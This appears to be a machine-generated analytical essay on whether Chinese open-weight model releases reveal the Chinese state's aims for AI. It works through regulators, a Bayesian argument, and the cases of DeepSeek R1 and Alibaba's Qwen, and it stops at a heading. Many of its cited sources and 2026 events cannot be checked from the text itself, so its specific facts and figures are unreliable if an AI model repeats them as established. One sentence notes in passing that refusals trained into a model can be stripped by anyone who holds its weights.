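# What Chinese open-weight model releases reveal about state intentions for AI

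## Open weights, the Chinese state and how a release can be evidence of intent

Chinese companies release many of their strongest artificial intelligence models as open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download the model's weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine what it produces for a given input. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells access, usually through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model running on someone else's computers. China's open-weight releases drew worldwide attention in January 2025, when DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou, released its model R1. Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) have since released strong open-weight models.

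China's party-state (the Chinese Communist Party and the government bodies it directs) polices the country's internet closely and treats AI as a strategic priority. Many observers have been puzzled that it lets companies give foreigners access to their model weights. Webster (2026), a Stanford specialist on Chinese technology policy, notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that people have speculated since DeepSeek's R1 that the state would make companies stop releasing weights, but the releases have continued. They might be evidence against the view that the Party wants advanced AI for itself alone. That depends on what a company gives up by publishing its weights, and on what a state with different aims would have allowed in the same position.

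### What publication gives away and what it keeps back

*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes a range of openness, from models that nobody outside the developer can use to models that anyone can download, under licences of varying strictness. It defines a model as open if its weights are free to download, use and modify. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can then run the model offline, train it further on private data and share copies.

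A company that serves a model through an API can raise the price, refuse a request or close an account, but it loses this power over anyone who downloads the weights. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) says the Chinese government, financial sector and military want weights in their own hands partly because they can then work with classified data and no foreign provider can cut them off. The same goes for a ministry or bank abroad that downloads a Chinese model. Nobody can recall the files, and after others have modified them and passed them along, neither the developer nor the regulator can see where they went.

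Many of the protections on a hosted model run on the developer's servers and are not part of the weights. DeepSeek acknowledged in a policy summary that users can modify a published model themselves and that the service-level safeguards do not come with it, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* ("DeepSeek states for the first time when it will not open-source", 2026), an article by the Shanghai news site 观察者网. DeepSeek posted the summary on 3 December 2026 and had removed it from its website by the next day. Refusals trained into the weights do come with the model, but Anthropic's *2028* (2026) points out that anyone who has the weights can remove them.

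A good deal stays behind all the same. Meinhardt and colleagues profiled four model families, from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. In each case the developer published the architecture and code with the weights, and a technical report within about three weeks. Developers rarely share their training data or the full code for training, in China or elsewhere. The recipient therefore gets a finished product that it can adapt, and no recipe for the next one beyond what the report discloses. (The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a definition of open-source AI, requires the training code and detailed information about the training data as well as the weights, though not the data itself. When Chinese officials and companies speak of "open source" models they usually mean open weights.)

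Downloading a model also does not provide the hardware to run it, which can cost millions of dollars for the most capable models at full capacity, according to Webster. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publication changes little because most people could not run the models on a scale that would threaten China's security, and the United States, which could, already has stronger ones. The engineer works for a company that gains from publishing, but the reasoning is sound as long as Chinese models trail American ones. In August 2026, Webster cited Silicon Valley estimates that put the gap at roughly six months. Published models also become outdated, so a state could let its companies release one generation after another and still hold back the generation it cared about.

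### Who in China could stop a release

Chinese legal scholars have proposed rules on which model weights companies may publish. Cheung and Wang found that these proposals had not reached legislation as of August 2026. Officials have other ways to control which weights companies publish.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, controls which AI services may reach the Chinese public. *Red Open Source* (Tomek, 2025), a master's thesis on DeepSeek and Alibaba, lists compulsory registration of algorithms among the state's tools, along with barriers to market entry, subsidies and state shareholdings. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), from the Takshashila Institution in India, reports that 820 language models were on the regulator's register by early 2026. The main rule on generative AI, from 2023, covers services to the public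 inside China. It largely does not cover model weights posted on Hugging Face, the American site where developers commonly download open models, though a company that needs the regulator's goodwill at home has reason to be careful abroad.

The Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology handle exports and keep the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export (the export catalogue). In October 2026 they proposed adding 23 AI technologies to it, as the state news agency Xinhua reported in *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology supervises the telecoms, electronics and software industries and works on their technical standards. The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, steers investment, and in July 2026 it issued an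 action plan for AI cooperation with developing countries. The last two bodies seem better placed to support a company or deny it support than to forbid it from releasing model weights.

The Party leadership under Xi Jinping sits above the ministries and can settle a question for all of them, but so far it has not settled the question of open weights. In a July 2026 speech, Xi called on countries to "encourage open source and openness" and, in the next of four points, to "ensure security and controllability". Webster treats the pairing as significant. The 2023 rule likewise commits the state to equal emphasis on development and security, and he judges that the government has not yet decided how to balance the two.

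Much of the pressure on companies is informal. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) recounts a July 2026 Reuters report that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. Those companies could learn what worried the government without any change in the law. Meinhardt and colleagues mention reports of travel restrictions on some DeepSeek executives, and they recall the crackdown on Chinese technology platforms that began in late 2020. Subsidies also give the state leverage, because it can withdraw them. According to Kotasthane and colleagues, provincial governments issue vouchers that cover 20 to 50 per cent of the cloud computing costs of training a model.

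Given all this, Webster has no doubt that Beijing could have stopped the publication of DeepSeek V4, Z.ai's GLM 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, through legal or other means. It follows that officials did not regard publication as an unacceptable risk. Permission alone does not support a much stronger conclusion.

### The exclusive-control view and three readings of openness

The exclusive-control view holds that the Party wants advanced AI, and the power it brings, for itself alone. The case for it rests mostly on incentives. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential version of it in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that a lead of months might be enough. He also argues that it would remove old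 weaknesses of dictatorship at home, since robotic police and soldiers would not mutiny and loyal AI systems could assess every citizen for dissent. Aschenbrenner cites the Party's mass surveillance, its detention of Uyghurs and its suppression of Hong Kong as grounds for expecting the worst, but admits, "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP".

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raises a related worry in a passage quoted by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), where he names China as the country most likely to surpass the United States in AI. He too is writing about systems much stronger than the models people can download today. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) defines "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and able to do anything a person can do through a computer. Anthropic argued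 in May 2026 that the Party is "highly motivated to establish China as the leading AI power" and already uses AI to censor, repress ethnic minorities and hack foreign targets. The company has an interest in making this argument because it competes with Chinese developers and, in the same document, asks Washington to tighten their supply of chips, though surveillance in Xinjiang is documented independently of Anthropic.

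None of this quite shows that the Chinese state wants AI for itself alone. A government can want the best models, use them for repression, and still be glad to see weaker ones spread. The essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* makes a similar objection to Amodei, who concedes that the most likely victims of the Party's AI-enabled repression are the Chinese people. Evidence that a state wants control at home is at best indirect evidence that it wants to deny the technology to everyone else.

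There are three main ways to read the releases. The most generous reading, which I call lasting openness, is that the party-state accepts the wide diffusion of advanced AI and would still accept it if China took the lead. Some commentators saw this position in Xi's July speech, but Webster thinks they read too much into one line.

A second reading is that openness serves commerce and influence. Companies publish because it helps them, and officials approve because it helps China's standing. This reading does not address the state's final aims. Kotasthane and colleagues give five explanations of this kind: Chinese models are cheap to train, they bring prestige, they undercut the prices of American rivals, the state can absorb the cost, and free models create demand for Chinese cloud services and hardware. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, compares the models' appeal with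 that of earlier Chinese telecoms projects in countries such as Ethiopia, which also seemed at first to come without conditions.

The third reading is conditional openness, in which the party-state permits publication only while China is behind or while the models are not decisive. CNAS (2026), the Center for a New American Security in Washington, expects openness and security to become harder to reconcile as Chinese models approach the frontier, the level of the strongest existing models. Kotasthane and colleagues combine this reading with the commercial one. They expect gradual restrictions from around late 2028, after the Chinese market has consolidated, foreign users have come to depend on Chinese technology and cheap models have pushed down American prices. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* instead predicts a mixture of opening and closing, both in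 the national interest.

| | While China is behind | If China led or models became decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive control | The state allows releases that cost it little | The state keeps the strongest models from others |
| Lasting openness | Releases continue | Releases continue, the strongest models included |
| Commerce and influence | Companies publish where it brings customers or goodwill, and close models where fees pay better | Depends on what then pays; the state's choice stays open |
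| Conditional openness | The state allows releases | The state restricts the strongest models; weaker ones may still appear |

Almost all the evidence to date belongs in the middle column, where the four rows barely differ. Some of the readings can also be true together. A state that wanted exclusive control would probably practise conditional openness first, and the commercial reading is compatible with nearly any final aim. Only lasting openness flatly contradicts the exclusive-control reading, and most of the cases that would test it have not happened yet.

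### How far a release should move an opinion

Bayes' rule, the theorem in probability that relates evidence to belief, makes this precise. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the release = odds before the release × P(release | exclusive control) ÷ P(release | other aims)

The likelihood ratio is the chance that a state wanting exclusive control would allow the release, divided by the chance that a state with any other aims would. If the ratio is 1, the release is not evidence either way about whether the state wants exclusive control. The further the ratio falls below 1, the more strongly the release counts against the view that it does.

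Some invented figures illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose an observer starts by giving the exclusive-control view a 50% chance, or odds of 1 to 1. A state that wanted exclusive control but was still behind might allow releases with probability 0.7, since they earn money and goodwill and give its main rival nothing new. Suppose a state without that aim would allow them with probability 0.9. The likelihood ratio is then 0.7 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.78, so the odds fall to 0.78 to 1 and the probability falls from 50% to about 44%.

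Now suppose that China led. A state seeking exclusive control would hardly ever release its best model, say with probability 0.1. Many other governments would also hesitate to publish a decisive technology, so let their probability be 0.6. The ratio drops to one sixth, and the probability that China seeks exclusive control falls from 50% to about 14%. The same release is now far stronger evidence because its probability differs much more between the two hypotheses.

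With the first set of figures, a ban would be more informative than a release. The state that wants exclusive control would block publication with probability 0.3, and the other state would do so with probability 0.1. A ban would therefore triple the odds that the state wants exclusive control, raising the probability from 50% to 75%. This is one reason to examine the few restrictions Chinese officials have floated more closely than the many releases they have allowed.

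Counting releases does not help much either. Ten releases, each with a ratio of 0.78, would lower a 50% probability to about 7%, but only if each were an independent test of the state's aims. They all happen under one policy and while China trails, and the companies imitate each other, so ten releases are closer to one observation than to ten.

The result also depends on the starting figure. An observer who begins at 80% is still at about 76% after the first calculation. Webster makes the related point that people will be puzzled that Beijing has not banned open releases only if they already hold a theory under which it should have. Webster compares them to the American scholars who kept asking why a richer China had not become a democracy.

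### Ordered, encouraged, tolerated or unnoticed

These calculations assume that the state made a decision, but its involvement can vary from release to release. Officials may have ordered the company to publish. They may have encouraged publication with plans, money or praise but left the choice to the company. They may have tolerated the release, knowing about it and choosing not to stop it when they could have. Or they may have noticed it only after the files were public.

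A state order to release a model would reveal the most about intent, because it would show that the state chose diffusion over control. Encouragement shows that officials expected some benefit, but not which one. Toleration shows that they did not think the harm was worth acting to prevent. A release that no official noticed in time would have happened whatever the state wanted, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it should not change anyone's view of the state's intentions.

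Most of the known evidence is consistent with the state encouraging or tolerating open-weight releases. Meinhardt and colleagues report that the state has supported developers of open-weight models mainly by creating favourable conditions, with little direct subsidy. One policy document, for instance, encouraged academic organisations to consider open-source contributions when assessing scholars. DeepSeek seems to have succeeded with little or no state help. Cheung and Wang go further and describe openness as a calculated national strategy, but they add that companies had their own reasons for it. When officials announce a strategy after companies have acted, it can be hard to tell whether they had planned it.

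The companies have commercial reasons to release open weights. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said in an interview that the company's flagship model was closed in 2024, and that its leaders changed their minds after R1 because they saw that a developer could become famous by publishing and still earn money from its API. Openness was also necessary to enter the American market, where "people just don't accept your API" if the company is Chinese. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, which would be odd if Beijing had given a general order to publish.

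Z.ai's investors include state entities, which can press for or against a release. But attributing the decision to the state requires evidence of that pressure, such as an instruction, a condition attached to funding, or testimony from someone present at the discussions. Tomek, whose thesis stresses the Party's hold over the industry, still finds market competition an equally strong force in it.

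If the releases stop, the same care will be needed in inferring the state's intentions. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said in March 2024, before the company had published its Kimi models, that open-sourcing "would very likely be irrational" for a company with a leading model, and that laggards were the ones who might do it. Kotasthane and colleagues quote the remark as an example of commercial realism. A Chinese company that pulled ahead and then closed its models would be doing what Yang described, whether or not the government had told it to.

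## DeepSeek R1: a company's choice that the state adopted

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. In the company's own tests, R1 matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics, coding and reasoning. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 about four months earlier. R1 alarmed investors so much that the chipmaker Nvidia soon suffered the biggest one-day loss in market value of any company in American stock market history. Within a month of the release, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had attended meetings with China's premier and with Xi Jinping. Evidence from before the release points to a decision that Liang had made long before senior officials showed any interest in the company, rather than to a plan by the Chinese state.

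### The company and what it published

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang co-founded and that trades using mathematical models. Liang is also DeepSeek's controlling shareholder, according to The Star's *Footage shows DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng in meeting with Chinese Premier* (2025). The journalist Yu Lili reported in *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) that High-Flyer had spent 1 billion yuan on a computing cluster with about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, at a time when no more than five companies in China had that many. Liang told Yu that he had also approached venture capital firms, but they wanted products and a quick exit, and he wanted to do research.

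High-Flyer therefore funded DeepSeek itself. DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round only in June 2026, when it raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), two people with direct knowledge told The Information. So in January 2025 it apparently had no state investor who could have pressed Liang to publish R1 or hold it back. Officials had other leverage, since hedge funds and AI companies both need regulators' goodwill.

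DeepSeek (2025) published R1's weights under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, modify and sell the model with almost no conditions. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that the licence for its previous model, V3, released in December 2024, had limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use. DeepSeek also published six smaller models, made by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on R1's outputs, a process called distillation. The smallest has 1.5 billion weights, against 671 billion for R1, so people without a data centre could run it. DeepSeek also let its customers distil R1, so a competitor could copy some of its abilities without downloading it.

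DeepSeek did not release its training data or training code. Brazil (2025), in *DeepSeek's Background Raises Multiple Concerns*, notes that without the code, outsiders could not check which chips the company had used, which mattered because of American export controls.

R1 is much better known than DeepSeek's earlier models, but the company had already published the weights of those too, under a stricter licence. It released V2 in May 2024, and that model was so cheap to run that ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent all cut their prices in response. V3 followed in December.

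### Liang's reasons

Liang had given interviews to only one outlet, a sub-brand of the Chinese business publication 36Kr, in May 2023 and July 2024. In the first, he said that DeepSeek planned to share most of its training results publicly and could do so while making money. He wanted even small apps to be able to use large models cheaply, "instead of monopolizing the technology in the hands of a few people and companies". Asked how DeepSeek would differ from the big technology companies, he said they might tie their models to their own platforms, while DeepSeek's would be open.

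ChinaTalk's *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China's AI Race* translates the second interview, which took place after V2 had made the company known in the industry. The interviewer asked what would protect DeepSeek if it gave its inventions away. Liang replied that secrecy would delay competitors only briefly, since even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up, and that the company's lasting advantage was its team and what the team had learned. He said that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing and that engineers find it rewarding when others follow their work. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one". He also promised that DeepSeek would not switch to closed models as OpenAI and Mistral had.

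Some of his reasons were patriotic. He thought China had spent thirty years living off other people's innovations and should now contribute its own. He also thought Chinese chipmakers struggled because they lacked a technical community and got their information second-hand. Officials in Beijing want much the same things, which helps explain why they could embrace DeepSeek so easily afterwards, but these shared goals do not show that he was following their orders.

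Founders tend to present themselves well in interviews, and Liang was trying to recruit researchers who would like the idea of open work. But he had announced the policy 20 months before R1, when DeepSeek had no political standing to protect, and the company then followed it. That early date makes it less likely that the interviews were cover for a state plan.

### How officials responded

On the afternoon of 20 January, hours after the release, Liang spoke at a symposium chaired by Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranking leader. The state broadcaster CCTV reported the meeting that evening and named Liang among nine speakers. According to Geopolitechs, a newsletter that translated the report, he was the only speaker from a company building large language models. The others included bankers, robotics experts, a champion gymnast and the deputy director of the National Library.

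The coincidence of dates shows that some senior officials knew of DeepSeek by mid-January, but not that they knew what the company was about to publish. Li's office must have invited Liang before R1 was out, and Meinhardt and colleagues attribute the invitation to the attention that V3 had attracted. The symposium was held to collect comments on the premier's draft annual work report, and the official account does not mention open source or any DeepSeek model. The premier held a similar symposium the following January, and Geopolitechs' *MiniMax Founder Becomes Second AI Entrepreneur to Meet China's Premier* records that the founder of MiniMax, another AI company, took part.

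A week after the release, CGTN (2025), China's state-run international broadcaster, ran an admiring profile of Liang with translated excerpts from his two interviews. The profile brought his account of why DeepSeek existed to foreign audiences.

Xi held his own symposium with dozens of entrepreneurs on 17 February. It was the first high-level meeting on the private economy since 2018, according to Yicai's *China Holds First High-Level Symposium on Private Economy in Six Years* (2025). Liang's presence is documented too, though less prominently. He was not one of the six business leaders who spoke, and the main reports by CCTV and Xinhua did not name him. A social media account belonging to the state broadcaster named him, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek founder confirmed in the meeting with Xi*, and official footage shows him in the room. Xinhua's *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development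 of private sector* (2025) presents the speech as being about private business in general. The guests included makers of cars, phones and animal feed, so an invitation was hardly a reward for publishing model weights.

DeepSeek may not have welcomed all this attention. A few days earlier, the Party secretary of its home province, Zhejiang, had met local technology companies, but DeepSeek was not among them. Trivium China's *Did DeepSeek turn down a government invite?* (2025) guesses that the company declined because provincial officials could not supply the computing power it lacked.

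Government offices meanwhile began to use the models. Meinhardt and colleagues cite a March 2025 report that at least 72 local government agencies had built versions of DeepSeek into their systems. State media described how local data administrations and technical partners adapted the models and sent feedback to DeepSeek's developers. The company also reportedly installed models on the premises of other public-sector clients. This adoption is publicly documented, though the exact number of agencies depends on the source. It is good evidence that officials found the models useful, but weaker evidence about openness towards foreigners, because DeepSeek could have given the weights to Chinese agencies privately.

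The evidence for the restrictions on DeepSeek's staff is much thinner. The Information's *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded* reported in March 2025 that company executives had barred some of its model developers from traveling abroad freely, citing three unnamed people familiar with the company. Two other sources said that the Zhejiang government had begun screening potential investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* adds that staff had to hand in their passports, but that it remained unconfirmed whether the company or the authorities had ordered this. Only the investor screening is clearly an act of the state in these reports.

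The Wall Street Journal had reported earlier that month that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. According to The Standard's *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*, there was no formal ban, but executives were told to visit America and its allies only when necessary, report their plans before leaving, and brief officials on their return about whom they had met. Liang turned down an invitation to the Paris AI summit that February, though the report does not establish why. Another founder reportedly cancelled a trip to the United States in 2024 on instructions from Beijing, which would mean officials were already worried about AI executives' travel before R1 existed.

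In May 2026 Bloomberg reported, again from unnamed sources, that these controls had spread to other private AI companies, whose researchers had to surrender their passports to their employers. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* explains that companies sometimes present the arrangement as their own policy and sometimes as government guidance. The restrictions probably exist, because several news organisations with their own sources have described similar measures over more than a year, though no single report would prove much. In DeepSeek's case, it is uncertain who first asked for them.

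### Baidu, Z.ai and the rush to publish

R1 also changed the behaviour of DeepSeek's competitors. The most striking case was the search company Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models. In June 2025, Baidu released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) attributes the change to commercial motives, since open models could lower Baidu's costs and draw developers to its AI chips and its software framework for building models. This is an outsider's interpretation, and Baidu's management may have had other reasons.

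Several others moved in the same direction. Tencent first put DeepSeek's models into its consumer products, then from May 2025 released more of its own work in video, vision and 3D. Moonshot published Kimi K2 in July, and Z.ai published GLM-4.5 later that month. Even the food delivery company Meituan and the video site Bilibili began to train and release models. ByteDance published only some specialised models and research tools.

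Z.ai is the most useful case because someone inside the company has described the decision. Li Zixuan, the product director cited in the previous section, discussed it in The Cognitive Revolution's *China's AI Upstarts*, a recording first released on the ChinaTalk podcast. He first said that Z.ai wanted to contribute to research. He then said that Americans who would never send data to a Chinese company's API might still run its model through an American hosting service or on their own chips. Fame in the United States also matters in China, he said, because Chinese technology media follow what well-known Americans say about Chinese models. Cheung and Wang quote Li as saying R1 taught the company that "you need to expand the cake first and then take a bite of it".

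One of his interviewers, Nathan Lambert of the American research institute Ai2, supported this from the customer's side. Lambert said he could not sign up for a Chinese company's API at work, but he does use the outputs of several Chinese models to train his own. Open weights had let Z.ai and its rivals reach people like Lambert, although he does not pay them anything for it.

Z.ai was releasing open models before R1. Li told AI Proem that the company had been well known among open-source developers for years, going back to when it published under the name of the Tsinghua University group it grew out of. In 2025 it changed its policy on its flagship model. Li attributed the change to DeepSeek's example and did not mention officials. An employee speaking to an American podcast might avoid that subject, and a company that had seen Liang in the same room as Xi could reasonably have concluded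 that publishing was politically safe. But the commercial explanation is sufficient, and it also fits Baidu, which had a cloud business and chips to sell.

### Was the release state strategy?

There are real grounds for suspecting state involvement. Brazil shows that DeepSeek and High-Flyer sit in a heavily subsidised Hangzhou technology district that local and national authorities want to turn into a Chinese Silicon Valley. The district is built around a laboratory organised by the provincial government, Zhejiang University and Alibaba, which recruits researchers for the area. Liang studied at Zhejiang University under Xiang Zhiyu, a machine vision expert, some of whose papers and patents concern drone swarms and battlefield vehicles. In 2011 the two published a paper together on tracking objects with a camera.

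This evidence describes the conditions DeepSeek worked in. The subsidies probably made it easier to hire engineers, and Meinhardt and colleagues argue that decades of state spending on education produced those engineers. None of it concerns the decision to publish R1. Military connections, if they mattered at all, would more naturally have led officials to keep the model secret. As the previous section noted, DeepSeek also seems to have had little or no direct state help.

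Official documents favoured open source before 2025, including the national AI plan of 2017 and the Global AI Governance Initiative that China announced in 2023. Meinhardt and colleagues describe the language as often vague. It would have mildly encouraged a company that wanted to publish its models, by reassuring it. However, most of the material that Cheung and Wang use to show a calculated strategy dates from after R1, when officials had a success to explain.

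The other companies' behaviour is stronger evidence. If Beijing had settled on open flagships as a national strategy by 2024, Baidu, one of the country's largest technology companies, and Z.ai, which came out of a leading state university, would probably have adopted it early. Both kept their flagships closed, and Baidu's chief executive publicly argued for closed models. They opened their flagships only after DeepSeek, a hedge fund's subsidiary, had shown that openness worked.

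*On China's open source AI trajectory*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, also argues that companies chose open models, to catch up with American rivals and win users quickly. It says the government then "picked up a high-impact national strategy" that already had influence abroad. The newsletter is probably right about who chose open weights. It also argues that AI was probably a fringe issue for the government before R1, but "fringe" seems too strong for a government that had a national AI plan and had regulated chatbots since 2023.

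A secret instruction to Liang remains possible, since the Party does not publish such things. But no document or witness has emerged, and the Party would have been telling him to do what he had already announced and was already doing. Officials at most mildly encouraged the release of R1 itself, and perhaps only tolerated it. They may not even have considered whether to allow it before the files were public.

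DeepSeek's later releases are better evidence of intent, because by February 2025 nobody in Beijing could have overlooked the company. It released some of the software it uses to train and run models efficiently, and in March it released an updated V3 under the same permissive licence as R1, as participants noted in *DeepSeek-R1: does it conform to OSAID?*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum. Officials who had just met Liang, and whose colleagues were installing his models in government offices, let the releases continue. They knowingly accepted that foreigners would get the models too, and they seem to have thought the benefits were worth it.

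The reported controls on travel and investment suggest that Chinese officials wanted to hold on to the people and companies that can build the next model. According to The Decoder's summary of the Wall Street Journal report, officials feared that experts would leak sensitive information abroad, that American companies would acquire valuable technology, or that a foreign government would detain executives to use as bargaining chips. The controls are consistent with a state that regards finished models as expendable and the ability to make them as strategic. But a government with no wish for exclusive control might impose the same controls to protect a valuable industry, so they do little to show which explanation is right.

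R1 counts against a crude form of the exclusive-control view, in which the Party would restrict access to any strong Chinese model as soon as it recognised one. It is much weaker evidence against the view that the Party would restrict only a decisive model, because R1 roughly matched a system that an American company was already selling, and its publication gave the United States no capability that it lacked.

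## Alibaba's Qwen: open models beside closed flagships

DeepSeek has published one flagship model after another. Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud computing company also based in Hangzhou, gives away most of its Qwen models but has usually sold the strongest only as a service. In August 2026 it published its flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, but in November it kept the next one, Qwen4-Max, closed. Because the same company made opposite choices about three months apart, its case helps separate commercial motives from political ones.

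### Which models Alibaba published

Alibaba reserves the name Max for its top models. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the Max line began in January 2025, and until August 2026 Alibaba offered those models only through its API and chat app, while publishing the weights of smaller ones.

Alibaba has changed which models it releases openly over time. In April 2025 it published Qwen3, which Ding (2025) treated as the company's flagship in *Alibaba rolls out latest flagship AI model in post-DeepSeek race*. That September it introduced the larger Qwen3-Max, with a trillion weights (also called parameters), and sold access to it without publishing them. Qwen3-Max scored slightly below a smaller Qwen3 model on one independent index, and anyone could already download the smaller model, so exceptional ability is very unlikely to be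 why Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max closed. Its successors, up to the model described in *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, also stayed closed.

| Date | Model | Weights available for download? |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Qwen3 | Yes |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Next, 80 billion parameters | Yes |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | No |
| February–March 2026 | Qwen3.5, several sizes up to 397 billion parameters | Yes |
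| April 2026 | Qwen3.6, 27 and 35 billion parameters | Yes |
| By August 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | No |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max, 2.4 trillion parameters | Yes, in a reduced version |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8, 27 billion parameters | Yes |
| November 2026 | Qwen4-Max, 2.4 trillion parameters | No |

The downloadable version of Qwen3.8-Max has a different name from the commercial product, which makes the model's status easy to get wrong. Alibaba launched the model at the start of August and promised to release the weights the following week, according to Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*. Qwen posted the weights on 12 August as Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, according to its GitHub release log. On Hugging Face, Qwen describes this as the first open release of a Max-class model.

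Alibaba held some features back from the downloadable model, which accepts only text and has to reason before every answer. The hosted version also accepts images and video, can answer without reasoning, includes Alibaba's own tools and handles far longer documents by default.

The licence resembles the permissive MIT License that DeepSeek used for R1, but products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must credit the model. A company that sells access to the model, or sells a work assistant built on it, needs a separate licence once its revenue passes $50 million over twelve months, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. Alibaba released the smaller Qwen3.8 model under Apache 2.0, a standard licence with no such thresholds. An earlier Qwen licence, listed in ScanCode LicenseDB, also had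 a threshold, requiring companies to ask permission if their product had more than 100 million monthly users.

Alibaba then launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November, through its API and its own apps. In its launch post, Alibaba did not mention publishing the weights or give a reason for withholding them, according to PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum. *阿里正式发布Qwen4* ("Alibaba officially releases Qwen4"), from the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, confirms that Alibaba promised to publish the small and medium-sized Qwen4 models. Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026) contrasts the decision with earlier Qwen flagships, but Qwen3.8-Max was the only Max model released with open weights.

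Safety is one possible motive for keeping this model closed. Stan reports that Alibaba removed training data meant to improve the model's skill at cyberattacks and trained it not to help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. But Alibaba has released the weights of other strong models, and it did not connect its safety work to the decision to withhold these.

By PyTorchKR's count, Qwen4-Max came first on four of the 16 benchmarks in Alibaba's announcement. On the other 12, it trailed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Moonshot's Kimi K3.1. In one test of command-line work, it scored 48.5, against 67.2 for Kimi K3.1. Qwen4-Max would therefore have been an unlikely first choice if officials had decided to start keeping China's most powerful models closed.

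### The dispute inside the company

Alibaba's staff disagreed about how openly to release its models. Cheung and Wang cite a report of 30 January 2026 by The Paper, a Shanghai news site, which described a technical team that wanted to release weights in full and managers who prioritized API revenue. Cheung and Wang add that the split may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, then chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud.

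That last detail is doubtful, because Zhou stayed at Alibaba. Caixin Global (2026) reported that when Alibaba replaced him as the cloud unit's technology chief in April, it left him in charge of the unit that develops its models. In June he became the group's chief scientist. 正见TrueView (2026) notes in *周靖人走下主舞台* ("Zhou Jingren leaves the main stage") that Alibaba denied rumours of his departure, but argues that each grander title left him with less control over the business.

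Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical lead, resigned in March. FT中文网's *China’s Alibaba shifts towards revenue over open-source AI*, a Financial Times article from April 2026, describes him as a leading advocate of open models. Senior managers had been pressing him about the resources used to train them, especially after MiniMax, Z.ai and Moonshot released models that were better at coding. A person familiar with Alibaba's strategy complained that Lin's team cared too much about rankings and open source, "which doesn't provide value for the cloud business".

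Others explained the resignation differently. Lu (2026), in *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says*, quotes a source who blamed Alibaba's habit of making teams compete on the same project. CnTechPost's *Alibaba CEO reaffirms open-source AI strategy after exec departures* (2026) points to a plan to split the Qwen team into several units, which would have left Lin with much less to manage. All of these could have contributed. Insiders might avoid mentioning political pressure to journalists, but they describe an ordinary quarrel over money and authority.

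Chief executive Eddie Wu told staff on 5 March that Alibaba would keep its open-source strategy. According to CnTechPost, the company was also trying to work out how much it was losing in API sales by giving weights away. By April it had released a series of closed models, and the managers who favoured them seemed to have won, but four months later Alibaba published the weights of a Max model for the first time.

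Competition probably explains the reversal. While Alibaba kept its best models closed, Moonshot and Z.ai took turns leading the rankings of open models. Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max within days of Moonshot launching Kimi K3. *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time* (Lv, 2026) says that other Chinese companies had won market share with cheap open models, and that Alibaba wanted more influence over the coming market for AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

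### When publication pays

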